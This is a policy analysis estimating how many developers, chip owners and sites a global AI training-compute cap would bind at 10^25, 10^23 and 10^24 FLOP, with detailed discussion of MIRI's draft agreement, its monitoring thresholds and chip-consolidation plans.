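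### Clusters of a few thousand chips

A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 2,900 H100s for 100 days, or 790 for a year. Renting the chips for 100 days costs about $14 million, a tenth of the price at 10^26. Many start-ups have raised more than that. Inflection at one point rented 22,000 chips from CoreWeave, enough to perform 10^25 FLOP in about 13 days.

Many organisations unconnected to the leading laboratories own enough chips. The table gives examples from the State of AI Report's October 2026 list. It counts an H200 or GH200 as one H100, a chip of the newer Blackwell generation as 2.3, and an A100 as just under a third.

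| Cluster or owner | Country | Chips | Days to 10^25 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voltage Park, cloud company | United States | 24,000 H100 | 12 |
| JUPITER, national research centre | Germany | 23,536 GH200 | 12 |
| Firebird, cloud company | Armenia | 6,144 B200 | 21 |
| Alps, national supercomputer | Switzerland | 10,752 GH200 | 27 |
| Jane Street, trading firm | United States | 4,032 GB300 | 31 |
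| Naver, internet company | South Korea | 4,000 B200 | 32 |
| Yotta, cloud company | India | 8,192 H100 | 35 |
| ABCI 3.0, national research institute | Japan | 6,128 H200 | 47 |
| Isambard-AI, University of Bristol | United Kingdom | 5,448 GH200 | 53 |
| MareNostrum 5, national supercomputer | Spain | 4,480 H100 | 65 |
| Leonardo, national supercomputer | Italy | 13,824 A100 | 67 |
| Shaheen III, KAUST university | Saudi Arabia | 2,800 GH200 | 104 |

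Nine of these eleven countries have none of the twelve developers in the census. A cap at 10^25 FLOP would require their governments to accept inspections even though it would stop none of their companies. Some of the owners aren't AI companies. Jane Street trades securities, and the drug company Roche has 2,176 Blackwell chips spread over sites in the United States and Europe. Roche's chips could together reach 10^25 FLOP in 58 days if the company could link them without losing speed.

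Smaller shared systems would take many months to reach 10^25 FLOP. Denmark's Gefion, with 1,528 H100s, would need 190 days, and DeltaAI at the University of Illinois, with 608 GH200s, would need 477.

Apart from the five leading developers, about two dozen owners on the list already have the 2,900 H100e needed to reach the threshold in 100 days. That is a minimum, because the list covers only Nvidia chips whose owners or users are known. In July 2026 it included 460,904 working chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, according to Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026). These are a small fraction of the world's AI chips. Air Street Press warns that its figures are exact for national supercomputers but estimated for private fleets. Based on ownership data for the end of 2025, at most 1,500 owners could qualify, and a few hundred seems plausible.

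The number of sites is higher and even less certain. A site with 2,900 H100e draws about 3 megawatts, far too little for Epoch to find it reliably by satellite. The roughly 27 million H100e outside Epoch's database could fill at most 9,300 sites of that size. Since many of those chips are in much larger sites, the true number is more likely between several hundred and two thousand.

Enforcing a cap would require monitoring the users of these sites as well as the owners, because many owners share their machines. A run of 10^25 FLOP would use about 3% of a year's computing time on JUPITER, or 7% on Alps. A research group could obtain that much in several smaller allocations, saving the model at the end of each and resuming training in the next. The staff who allocate time on a national supercomputer would therefore have to keep a running total of the compute used to train each model, as would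 every cloud company with a few thousand chips to rent.

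## A level of 10^23 FLOP: hundreds of models and a single server

A cap of 10^23 FLOP would be a hundredth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It would forbid training at roughly the scale of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The first models above this level were DeepMind's AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which played the board game Go and date from 2017. None of the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared sets its cap this low. However, the EU uses 10^23 FLOP to decide which models its rules cover, and Epoch AI tries to list every model above that level.

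### Epoch AI's counts

In May 2025 at least 324 models had probably exceeded 10^23 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Of these, 156 counted as notable, and only 84 of the notable models had a specific compute estimate, so a count based on those 84 would have included about a quarter of the total. Many of the 324 were suspected cases. In July, when the European Commission published its test for general-purpose models, The Stack reported that Epoch had counted 201 models above the level and another 126 that might be.

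The newest count with a breakdown by country is Epoch AI's, which includes 453 models by early September 2025. The table compares it with the first census, from *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024).

| Developer's country | Models, April 2024 | Models, September 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 43 | 151 |
| China | 19 | 169 |
| United Kingdom | 6 | 9 |
| Any other single country | 10 | 61 |
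| Several countries | 3 | 63 |
| Total | 81 | 453 |

China's lead over the United States may come from how Epoch assigns models to countries. Rahman and colleagues treated Google DeepMind's models as multinational after the company's 2023 merger with Google Brain. If the newer count does the same, many of the 63 multinational models belong to an American company, and the United States is probably still ahead.

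The models come from many more countries than the four in the 10^25 census. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025), which uses Epoch's data, lists 20 countries and territories in its September 2026 update, including Bulgaria, Finland, Poland and Ukraine. India, Italy and Spain are missing, although each has a cluster that could perform 10^23 FLOP in less than a day. Their absence probably has more to do with what Epoch could find or estimate than with what those countries can do.

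Companies developed 71 of the 81 models in the first census, universities developed two, government institutions developed two, and companies and universities jointly developed the other six. The developers included Tsinghua University in Beijing and start-ups such as Baichuan, neither of which appears in the 10^25 census.

The models are more varied too. Epoch found biology and game-playing models above 10^23 FLOP, but none above 10^25. Of the 221 confirmed and suspected models in Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024), 198 were language models, and the rest included models for images, video, biological sequences and robotics. Some of the developers of these models would hardly expect an AI treaty to affect them. Rahman and colleagues list Runway, which makes a video generator, and Nvidia's robotics system CALM among those that may have passed the level.

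Epoch's list grew by about 15 models a month in 2025. At that rate it would reach nearly 700 by December 2026. In the 10^25 census, each developer had just under three models on average. If the same is true here, those models would come from about 250 developers. The real number is probably higher, because an organisation that trains only one small model is easy to overlook.

### How much the counts miss

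Epoch's September 2025 data includes release dates, so it can be used to check the older counts. The table's last column shows how many models in the newer data had come out by the date of each older count.

| Date | Epoch's count at the time, with suspected cases | Same date in the September 2025 data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of March 2024 | 167 | about 200 |
| October 2024 | 221 | about 304 |
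| End of May 2025 | 324 | about 420 |

The newer figures are 20% to 38% higher, even though they leave out models without a compute estimate. The gap is largest for China. Rahman and colleagues had confirmed 19 Chinese models by the end of March 2024, while the newer data has about 65 for that date. The American figure rose much less, from 43 to 64. Part of the increase comes from models that Epoch already suspected of exceeding 10^23 FLOP and later estimated. The September 2025 count is presumably too low as well.

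Epoch's criteria for notable models favour large ones. A model qualifies if it advances the state of the art, has over 1,000 citations, has over a million monthly users, is historically important or costs more than $1 million to develop. At $2 an hour for an H100, a training run costs $1 million at about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. Frontier models therefore qualify on cost when they are released, while a model at 10^23 FLOP has to qualify another way, such as by gaining users or citations, which can take years. Epoch says that at compute levels a hundred to a thousand times below the frontier, the true number of models could be four or more times its count of notable ones.

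The broader list of all models above 10^23 FLOP drops these criteria, but Epoch still has to find the models. For the first census, Rahman and colleagues checked the top model on each widely used benchmark, models on Hugging Face with at least a billion parameters and over 100 downloads, and the first 100 search results for a few keywords in each of 15 foreign languages. These searches would miss a mediocre model that a company uses only for its own customers. Some companies, such as Darktrace and McAfee with their security products, disclose too little for the researchers to judge whether their software belongs on the list. It can also be unclear whether a product has its own model. Salesforce's chatbot, for instance, might have used a custom model or OpenAI's.

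Some of the filters also removed small models that had been trained for a long time. When a developer had not disclosed enough to calculate training compute, Rahman and colleagues considered only models with at least 3 billion parameters. A model with 2 billion parameters passes 10^23 FLOP after about 8 trillion tokens, which is a lot of data but within the range developers now use.

Even for the models on the list, it is often uncertain whether training took more than 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI considers its "confident" compute estimates accurate within a factor of 3, "likely" ones within a factor of 10 and "speculative" ones within a factor of 30. A model with a "likely" estimate of 3 × 10^23 FLOP could have taken only 3 × 10^22. Such errors matter more at this level than at 10^26 because many more models are close to the threshold.

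Rahman and colleagues thought it would be useful to determine how many organisations can train models at this level, but left the question out of their study. A treaty body would need that number more than a list of models.

### Official uses of 10^23

The European Commission first proposed 10^22 FLOP as its indicative test for a general-purpose model and raised it to 10^23 after a public consultation, according to the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two versions, *EU Commission* (2025). In a footnote to the final guidelines, the Commission explains that its examples below 10^23 were research models from academic groups and non-profits, which it considered unrepresentative of what the AI Act should cover. The change spared university researchers, but a compute cap at 10^22 would bind them.

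The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP because that is the typical training compute for a model with a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. By the usual formula, a model of that size reaches 10^23 FLOP after 17 trillion tokens, and one with 7 billion parameters reaches it after 2.4 trillion. A model below the threshold is still covered if it can competently do a wide range of tasks.

Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) confirms that the threshold was still 10^23 in July 2026. The duties of developers above it include keeping technical documentation, respecting copyright and publishing a summary of the training data. But developers have to notify the Commission only about models above 10^25, so these duties do not produce a register of the hundreds of models in between. Developers that release their models under a free and open-source licence are also exempt from some documentation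 duties. The information requests that the Commission sent to more than 30 companies in August 2026 can have reached only a small share of the developers at this level.

President Biden's executive order, since revoked, also set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA and proteins. The general threshold was 10^26. EvolutionaryScale, a start-up, reported about 10^24 FLOP for its protein model ESM3 in 2024, ten times the biological threshold and 1% of the general one.

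Limiting the low threshold to one kind of data kept the number of affected developers small. A treaty could do the same, with a low cap for biology and a higher one for everything else. But the same chips can train models on proteins or text, so inspectors would have to watch the same machines as under a general cap at 10^23 and would also need to know what data each run used.

### What a run at 10^23 FLOP takes

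Manufacturers commonly sell H100s in servers of eight, and one such server can perform 10^23 FLOP in a year. The table uses the same assumptions as before and counts a B200 as 2.3 H100s.

| Equipment | Time to 10^23 FLOP, 16-bit | Time to 10^23 FLOP, 8-bit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One server with eight H100s | 362 days | 181 days |
| One server with eight B200s | 157 days | 79 days |
| Four servers with eight H100s each | 90 days | 45 days |
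| DeltaAI, University of Illinois | 5 days | 2 days |
| Gefion, Denmark | 45 hours | 23 hours |
| Colossus 2, SpaceXAI | 3 minutes | 1.5 minutes |

Renting the chips costs about $140,000, whether the developer uses 29 for 100 days or eight for a year. With 8-bit training, the cost could fall to about $70,000. Rahman and colleagues had estimated that a run at this level would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, based on cloud prices from December 2023.

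In its 2025 projections, Epoch assumes that an H100 costs $24,000 to $48,000 to buy, including its share of the server and networking. Eight would cost between $190,000 and $380,000, as much as renting them for 1.4 to 2.7 years. An organisation that already owns such a server pays mainly for electricity. At one kilowatt per chip, eight H100s use about 70,000 kilowatt-hours in a year, which costs about $7,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

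Few companies would choose to wait a year to train a model of this size on one server. Most developers bound by a cap would rather use a few dozen chips for a few months or a large cluster for a few days. The one-server case still matters because a treaty has to stop people who are willing to wait.

A developer may be able to download a model above the cap instead of training one. Nearly half of the 81 models in the first census were available to download, and 86% of those were trained with between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. A cap on new training would not remove the copies people already have, so it would forbid a university from training a model weaker than one its students can download. At this level the treaty would mostly prevent people from learning to train models, building specialised ones and improving on those already public.

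### Who could exceed it

Almost anyone with $140,000 to spend could buy enough compute to reach a cap of 10^23 FLOP, including small companies, university departments, hospitals, criminal groups and some private individuals. Most of them have no interest in training a language model, and many lack the skills.

Satellite images, the basis of Epoch's best data on large sites, don't help find a single server, which draws about 8 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car, and fits in an ordinary server room. Public lists of clusters are not much better, since they are incomplete even for large systems. One server also has only 8 H100s, half the number that the MIRI draft would let a site keep unmonitored.

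Ownership data sets only a very high ceiling on how many owners could have a server of eight H100e. The 4.4 million H100e outside the seven largest owners could supply 550,000 owners with eight each. The true number is far lower, but it could easily be in the tens of thousands. Even the low estimate of the chips smuggled into China, 290,000 H100e, would fill 36,000 servers.

The few surveys of small owners are too small to replace this ceiling with a real estimate. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal et al., 2024) surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions about the computing power they could use. It also calculated that four GPUs could retrain Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters, in 18 days. Pythia-1B was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP. At the same speed, the four GPUs would need about 1,000 days to reach 10^23 FLOP.

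An academic group with only a few chips of its own therefore falls somewhat short of being a capable actor. It becomes one if its university has a shared cluster or it wins a modest grant for cloud computing. The number of universities with such a cluster would be a better guide to the number of capable actors than the number of research groups, but a survey of 35 institutions can't provide it.

Cloud customers are even harder to count, because they don't appear in ownership data. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, a treaty body could ask the few cloud companies with 29,000 spare chips about their largest customers. For a run of 10^23 FLOP, dozens of companies routinely fill orders for the 29 chips needed, and a customer could divide the run among several of them.

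The count of states means little for the same reason. Twenty countries and territories have a developer known to have trained a model above 10^23 FLOP, and 33 countries have AI chips in public cloud regions, but a developer in any country with an internet connection can rent those chips. The number of sites is also open-ended, since even Pilz and Heim's estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres leaves out smaller server rooms.

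## A ban at 10^24 FLOP with monitoring from 10^22: the MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed proposal for a low cap is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which MIRI published in November 2025. Its fifteen articles would stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to do so safely. MIRI thinks that could take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement, other states would join, and a new technical body would coordinate inspections of chips and training runs.

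The draft bans new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need advance approval, and the technical body can pause them. People may keep using models that existed before the agreement, whatever their size, but may not add more than 10^23 FLOP of further training to them. No unmonitored site may hold more than 16 H100e, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The ban starts at a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's for frontier models.

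### How 16 chips fit with 10^24 FLOP

Inspectors would not routinely monitor sites with 16 H100e or fewer, so the ban works only if breaking it at such a site takes impractically long. Appendix D of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives a time of 731 days, assuming each H100 runs at its full rated speed for 16-bit numbers. The table compares this with 16-bit training at 40% utilisation and gives the rental cost at $2 per chip per hour.

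| Rule | FLOP | 16 H100s, MIRI's speed | 16 H100s, 16-bit at 40% | Rental cost, 16-bit at 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring starts | 10^22 | 7 days | 18 days | $14,000 |
| Limit on further training of older models | 10^23 | 73 days | 181 days | $140,000 |
| Ban on new training | 10^24 | 2 years | 5 years | $1.4 million |

MIRI estimates that a training run at the ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP would cost about a million dollars, which is close to the table's figure. It also says that a two-year run would be longer than any before it and that someone might notice it.

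The 16-chip limit suits the ban but is too loose for the two lower thresholds. Someone with 16 undeclared H100s could pass the 10^22 FLOP monitoring threshold in one to three weeks. MIRI accepts this because it thinks small-scale training probably poses little risk. The gap looks more serious for the 10^23 FLOP limit on modifying older models, which the same chips could exceed in two and a half to six months. Many of those models took far more than 10^24 FLOP to train. MIRI chose the limit to prevent large modifications to them, so by its own standard an unmonitored site could make one.

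The definition of a cluster affects how many owners the hardware limit reaches. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work on a job together. Two standard servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the limit. One server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200s, each equivalent to about 2.3 H100s, exceeds it. A business that bought one such server to run its own chatbot would have to declare it, even if it never trained a model.

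Ordinary computers could also put a building over the 16 H100e threshold. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so somewhere between 50 and 160 good home computers would be enough. Read literally, the rule covers some university computer rooms and gaming cafés. The draft leaves negotiators to refine its definition of AI chips, and they would presumably exclude such places.

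### Developers the ban adds

MIRI compares the ban with two near-frontier models from 2025: DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24. A cap at 10^25 would have allowed both. OpenAI had already trained other models well above 10^25, but DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, does not appear in Epoch AI's census at that level, so lowering the cap to 10^24 adds DeepSeek to the developers bound.

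Estimates from published figures put other developers in the same range. Falcon 180B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The same formula gives about 3 × 10^24 for Kimi K2, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, and 1.2 × 10^24 for the largest version of EXAONE 3.5, from South Korea's LG. The ban therefore adds the United Arab Emirates to the home countries in the 10^25 census, and it also adds South Korea if no company there has passed 10^25 yet.

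EvolutionaryScale's protein model ESM3 was trained with about 10^24 FLOP, which is the draft's limit. The draft lets the technical body authorise larger runs for medical technology, self-driving vehicles, safety evaluations and other uses it considers safe, so a model like ESM3 might qualify for an exception. It might be one of the harder cases to decide, because a model that designs proteins could help someone make a weapon.

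The MIRI draft agreement estimates that 50 to 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. The upper end is more plausible. Epoch AI found 33 models above 10^25 and about 325 above 10^23 at around that time, so about 100 were above 10^24 if the number rises by the same factor each time the threshold drops tenfold. The same method gives a rough number of developers today. With 15 to 25 developers above 10^25 and about 250 above 10^23, around 70 would be above 10^24, and a reasonable range is 50 to 100. They would come from about ten countries, compared with four or five at 10^25 and twenty at 10^23.

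Many more organisations could break the ban. At the end of 2025, at most 15,000 owners could have had the 290 H100e needed for a 100-day run at 10^24 FLOP, and the true number was probably in the thousands. Two of the shared systems that would take many months to reach 10^25 FLOP could reach 10^24 FLOP much sooner, Denmark's Gefion in 19 days and DeltaAI at the University of Illinois in 48.

### Developers who would need approval

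A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to submit its training code, data and an estimate of total compute. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the facility and approve the run in writing. They would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list, and the technical body could ask for copies of the model during training. If the model showed worrying abilities, the body could order a pause.

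This procedure is demanding for a run that may cost $14,000. A doctoral student in Finland, for example, might have to wait for an American and a Chinese inspector to arrive before starting one. A model with 7 billion parameters passes 10^22 FLOP after training on about 240 billion tokens, and one with 1 billion parameters after 1.7 trillion. Academic groups and non-profits train models of this size, which is why the European Commission dropped 10^22 as its test for general-purpose models.

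Nobody has counted the developers in this band. About 250 developers have a model above 10^23 FLOP, which sets a minimum for the two tiers together. Between 10^25 and 10^23, the number of developers grows about 3.5-fold for each tenfold fall in compute, and extending that trend to 10^22 gives nearly 900 developers above that level. The real figure could be several times higher, since small models are the easiest to overlook.

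The number of developers also understates the workload, because each run needs its own approval. The draft defines training runs to include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches for the best training settings, so a large enough experiment counts even if the laboratory would never release the resulting model. The draft lets the technical body reduce this workload by presuming approval for whole classes of safe work.

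### How many sites hold more than 16 H100e

MIRI describes 16 H100e as about the size of the cluster at a well-funded university lab. The draft's list of covered sites includes "every supercomputer", and MIRI concedes that some military and intelligence data centres would exceed the limit although their work is unrelated to AI. No register of such sites exists.

Appendix D describes cluster sizes with a Pareto distribution, in which the number of clusters above a given size rises by the same factor each time that size falls tenfold. MIRI fitted the curve to the database behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. In that database, companies owned about 80% of the computing power in 2025, and the share owned by governments and universities had fallen to about 15%, from about 60% in 2019. The database covers small clusters poorly, so the lower end of the curve is an extrapolation.

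The same kind of curve, starting from the nine sites known to have at least 290,000 H100e in late 2026, gives a rough count of sites. Among the largest sites, the number seems to grow about 14-fold for each tenfold drop in size. That factor can't hold for all smaller sizes, because sites with more than 16 H100e would then contain about 70 million H100e, and the world has a little over 50 million. The table therefore uses factors of six and ten. It also includes the dates in Appendix D by which authorities should have registered clusters of each size.

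| Minimum size, H100e | Time to 10^24 FLOP, MIRI's speed | Registered by | Sites, factor of six | Sites, factor of ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | day 1 | 21 | 26 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | day 1 | 120 | 260 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | day 10 | 740 | 2,600 |
| 100 | 117 days | day 100 | 4,500 | 26,000 |
| 16 | 2 years | year 2 | 19,000 | 160,000 |

Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres had enough power for about 100 H100e, which provides a check on the middle of the table. Many of those data centres have no AI chips, so the table's figure of 26,000 sites of that size is probably too high, though the world has added a great deal of AI hardware since 2023. The number of sites above 16 H100e is most likely in the tens of thousands, but it could exceed 100,000.

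In both versions of the estimate, at least three-quarters of the sites have between 16 and 100 H100e, but these sites hold only 4% to 16% of the chips counted. MIRI's curve has the same shape, since authorities register most of the chips quickly but reach most of the clusters late.

Almost every country with a research university or a bank probably has some of these sites. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly. It argues that if this continues, governments could no longer rule out large stocks of untracked chips. It also argues that nobody knows how much spread would be too much.

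### Finding the chips

The draft's methods for locating chips depend on the size of the site. Satellites and aircraft work well for sites with at least 10,000 H100e, which have visible substations and give off a lot of heat. Electricity records help at the same sizes. MIRI suggests inspecting every aluminium smelter, because a smelter uses enough power to hide a large data centre. Neither aerial surveillance nor electricity records work for a site with only 16 H100s.

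Appendix D rates four methods as very useful to a country searching its own territory for small clusters. The law would require owners to report their chips. Governments could buy chips outright, or offer cheap electricity to owners who move them to a monitored site. Police could pose as buyers and sellers to catch people building secret clusters. Investigators could watch the black market and the repair trade. Sales records, inspections, interviews and whistleblowers would help, but MIRI doesn't think a government could rely on them to find clusters this small.

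The methods that work best on small sites are mostly ones a state uses within its own borders, so other members of the agreement would have to trust its results. MIRI thinks cross-border stings would intrude too much on sovereignty. A foreign inspector could check samples of sales records, talk to technicians or ask for a short-notice inspection, but would need some reason to suspect a particular building. These limits matter more when a government deliberately overlooks a few hundred servers than when a company hides one.

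The registration dates roughly follow how quickly a site could break the ban. Authorities would register a cluster of 1,000 H100e by day 10, and it would need 12 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. They would register a cluster of 100 H100e by day 100, and it would need 117 days. The schedule has a gap just below 100 H100e. A site with 90 H100e could finish a forbidden run in 130 days, but Appendix D gives authorities up to two years to find it.

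The appendix's slower schedule also conflicts with Article V of the treaty, which requires each state to locate, register and consolidate every cluster above 16 H100e within 120 days. Either most states would miss that deadline for most of their sites, or negotiators would have to write the slower schedule into the agreement. The draft suggests a staged version as an alternative, but says this would give states more time to hide chips.

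Some chips are already hidden. The draft estimates that smugglers had brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China, in line with Epoch AI's later range. Even 100,000 chips, divided into groups of 16, would fill more than 6,000 sites that the agreement leaves unmonitored. The draft forbids owners from splitting up clusters to avoid registration and from networking small groups into a larger one. But 18 groups of 16 have 288 chips, enough for a 100-day run at 10^24 FLOP if the owner could link them without slowing the computation. This is partly why the draft restricts research on training across many separate sites.

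### Moving chips into fewer places

Once authorities have found the chips, the draft would reduce the number of sites that need monitoring. A data centre with more than 10,000 H100e could stay where it is, under its current owner, as long as inspectors could secure and monitor it. Chips in clusters below 1,000 H100e would have to move to larger facilities. Their owners would keep them and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now.

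Inspectors would have to be able to reach each facility quickly, for example within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights. If a state still had too many sites, the technical body could require it to consolidate further. States would update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Broken chips would count as working until the technical body certified their destruction, so nobody could write off a cluster and then repair it.

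On the estimates above, leaving only sites with at least 1,000 H100e would cut the number of sites from 19,000–160,000 to about 740–2,600. The lower figure is close to the number of nuclear facilities that the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors, which the draft cites as a precedent and puts at over 700. An inspectorate could conceivably cover that many sites, but not 100,000 server rooms.

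The move would be a large construction project. Clusters between 16 and 1,000 H100e hold roughly 1.6 million H100e under the lower estimate and 11 million under the higher one. Housing them would take between one and seven sites as large as Colossus 2. MIRI recognises that states might have to build extra capacity and that consolidation could take longer than finding the large sites. A hospital that keeps a server on site so that patient records never leave the building would also have to give up that arrangement if the server had more than 16 H100e.

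MIRI sees no good alternative for now short of destroying the chips. Current chips are too easy for their owners to tamper with for inspectors to rely on monitoring them remotely. Built-in security features could eventually make remote monitoring possible, and the draft cites an estimate that robust versions would take two to five years to develop. Small clusters might then be able to stay where they are, although authorities would still have to find them first.

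Consolidation leaves fewer sites to inspect, but all the existing sites still have to be found first. It also makes existing chips easier to disable if a state breaks the agreement, which is part of its purpose. Some governments might object to that more than to the inspections.

### Why MIRI accepts the burden

MIRI sets the ban low mainly because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. Researchers can predict how pretraining loss falls as compute rises, but they can't reliably tell from the loss whether a model will be able to do things like AI research. The predictions also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, but both are improving quickly. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and argues that the right response is to brake hard.

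MIRI also thinks current models may be close to some of the abilities it fears. When it explained its thresholds, AI companies had begun to say they couldn't rule out their models giving substantial help to novices making biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. MIRI assumed an agreement would take one to two years to negotiate. By then, better algorithms would let developers do more with 10^24 FLOP, so the limit has to start below the level that looks dangerous today.

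MIRI admits that the thresholds depend on two gambles. The first is that 10^24 FLOP is too little to build superintelligence with the algorithms and data that exist when the agreement begins. The second is that secret research afterwards won't make 10^22 FLOP enough. The list of approved techniques guards against secret research in monitored runs, because inspectors would reject any method invented after the agreement, but it doesn't cover runs on 16 undeclared chips. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training, because otherwise the largest cluster that is safe to leave unmonitored would keep shrinking until even home computers needed monitoring.

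The first gamble looks riskier than it did in 2025. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, 500 times the ban threshold. If a leading Claude model of 2026 took 5 × 10^25, which Anthropic's disclosure makes plausible, it exceeded the threshold by a factor of only 50. This smaller margin weakens the argument that MIRI was too cautious, though it doesn't show that 10^24 is too high.

MIRI concedes that practical considerations favour higher limits, but it chose not to give them much weight. It writes that 100,000 chips and a run of 10^26 FLOP are much more noticeable than 1,000 chips and a run of 10^24, and that a site with 16 H100s "unfortunately probably isn't reliably monitorable". It considers data centres with 100,000 chips easy to find and those with 10,000 probably fairly easy. It is unsure about 1,000 and expects the search to become quite difficult below 100. Even so, it says the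 hardware limit might have to fall to 8 H100e, which would make a single H100 server the largest unmonitored cluster.

MIRI also accepts that too low a threshold would waste a great deal of value, and says it isn't committed to these numbers. The head of the technical body could change them immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

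Some critics think enforceability should come first. One offered a hypothetical: if 10^20 FLOP were enough to build superintelligence, a single H100 could do it in little more than a day, and no treaty could stop that. On this view, negotiators should set limits at levels where inspectors can find violations, and plan on never having to enforce lower ones. This would favour a hardware limit of perhaps 1,000 H100e. But a site of that size can reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days at the speed MIRI assumes and 10^25 in about four months, so the ban's threshold would have to rise at least tenfold.

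### Sixteen chips or sixty-four

A more specific objection is that the limit of 16 H100s for unmonitored sites is stricter than necessary. One critic noted that the largest known training run, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, had not caused a catastrophe. At 50% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, 16 H100s would take 1,981 years to do that much computation. If better algorithms cut the compute required by a factor of ten, the time falls to 198 years. If the aim is for an unmonitored site to need about 50 years to match the frontier, it could then have about four times as many chips, or 64.

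The MIRI team replied that most of the disagreement comes from the compute level each side starts from. The draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP, a five-hundredth of the figure in the objection, because MIRI isn't confident that models between the two levels are safe. A developer with 64 H100s running at the speed MIRI uses in its estimates could break that ban in six months. The team also noted that an H100 runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which cuts the 50 years to 25.

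The reply is right about the arithmetic. A limit of 64 would make sense with a ban several times higher, but with a ban at 10^24 it would leave runs of ordinary length unmonitored. The critic's tenfold allowance for better algorithms is also small for 50 years. If efficiency kept improving threefold a year, it would use up that allowance in about two years, so the allowance is enough only if the restrictions on research work.

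The critic still has a point about the burden of the lower limit. With a factor of ten, about 41,000 sites would have at least 64 H100e, compared with 160,000 with at least 16. With a factor of six, about 6,300 sites would have at least 64, and 19,000 at least 16. Raising the limit to 64 would remove between two-thirds and three-quarters of the sites, including most of those that MIRI expects to be hard to find. Negotiators would have to decide whether a shorter list they could mostly complete is safer than a longer one with many gaps.

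### An earlier proposal for a global cap

An earlier draft treaty for a global compute cap also set its "moratorium threshold" at 10^24 FLOP, but it required regulation from 10^21 FLOP, a tenth of MIRI's monitoring threshold. One H100 can perform 10^21 FLOP in about a month, and renting it for that long costs around $1,400. Even the small open model Pythia-1B would have been above the regulation threshold.

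The earlier treaty also covered existing models, because it would have required states to ban possessing or using a system above 10^24 FLOP as well as developing one. Everyone who had downloaded a model such as DeepSeek-R1 would have had to delete it, and OpenAI and Google would have had to withdraw most of their products. The treaty would have bound hundreds of millions of people and businesses. MIRI's draft avoids this by letting people keep using older models, on the grounds that they are impossible to recall once their parameters are public.

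The earlier text's verification provisions were much less detailed. States would have reported their own "large concentrations of advanced hardware" and negotiated later about creating an inspection agency. The text defined a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, although developers mostly train with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a developer could have argued that most of its computation didn't count. It also didn't specify how large a concentration of hardware had to be, so it is impossible to calculate how many sites the treaty would have covered.

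## How the number bound by a fixed level grows

The counts so far describe 2025 and 2026. A cap that stayed at the same number of FLOP would bind more developers every year, because companies keep buying more chips and each generation of chips does more work per dollar. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning published a forecast of how fast the number of models above fixed levels would rise, and Epoch AI published another in May.

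### Epoch AI's forecast

Epoch first estimates the size of each year's largest training run by multiplying the money spent on the cluster, the computing speed each dollar buys and the length of the run. At the start of 2025, the leading cluster cost about $3 billion. At $36,000 per H100, the middle of Epoch's price range, that pays for about 83,000 chips, which perform 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Grok-3, which xAI released that February, was trained with 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so the starting point is about right.

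Spending on the largest cluster had been growing roughly threefold a year and computing speed per dollar 1.3-fold, and Epoch expected training runs to get about 13% longer each year. Multiplied together, these rates give growth in training compute of 4.4-fold a year, close to the historical trend of 4.6-fold.

The next step is to estimate how many smaller models there will be. Epoch compared the training compute of notable models from 2010 to 2024 with the largest runs of their time. A few models used nearly as much compute as the largest run, and many more used a small fraction of it. Epoch assumes that future models will be distributed similarly. If the largest run in some year takes 10^28 FLOP and developers release 100 notable models, the number above 10^26 FLOP is the number of those 100 that use more than a hundredth of the largest run's compute.

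Epoch worked through three scenarios, which differ in the inputs below.

| Input or result | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of the largest cluster, 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models with over a tenth of the largest run's compute, 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
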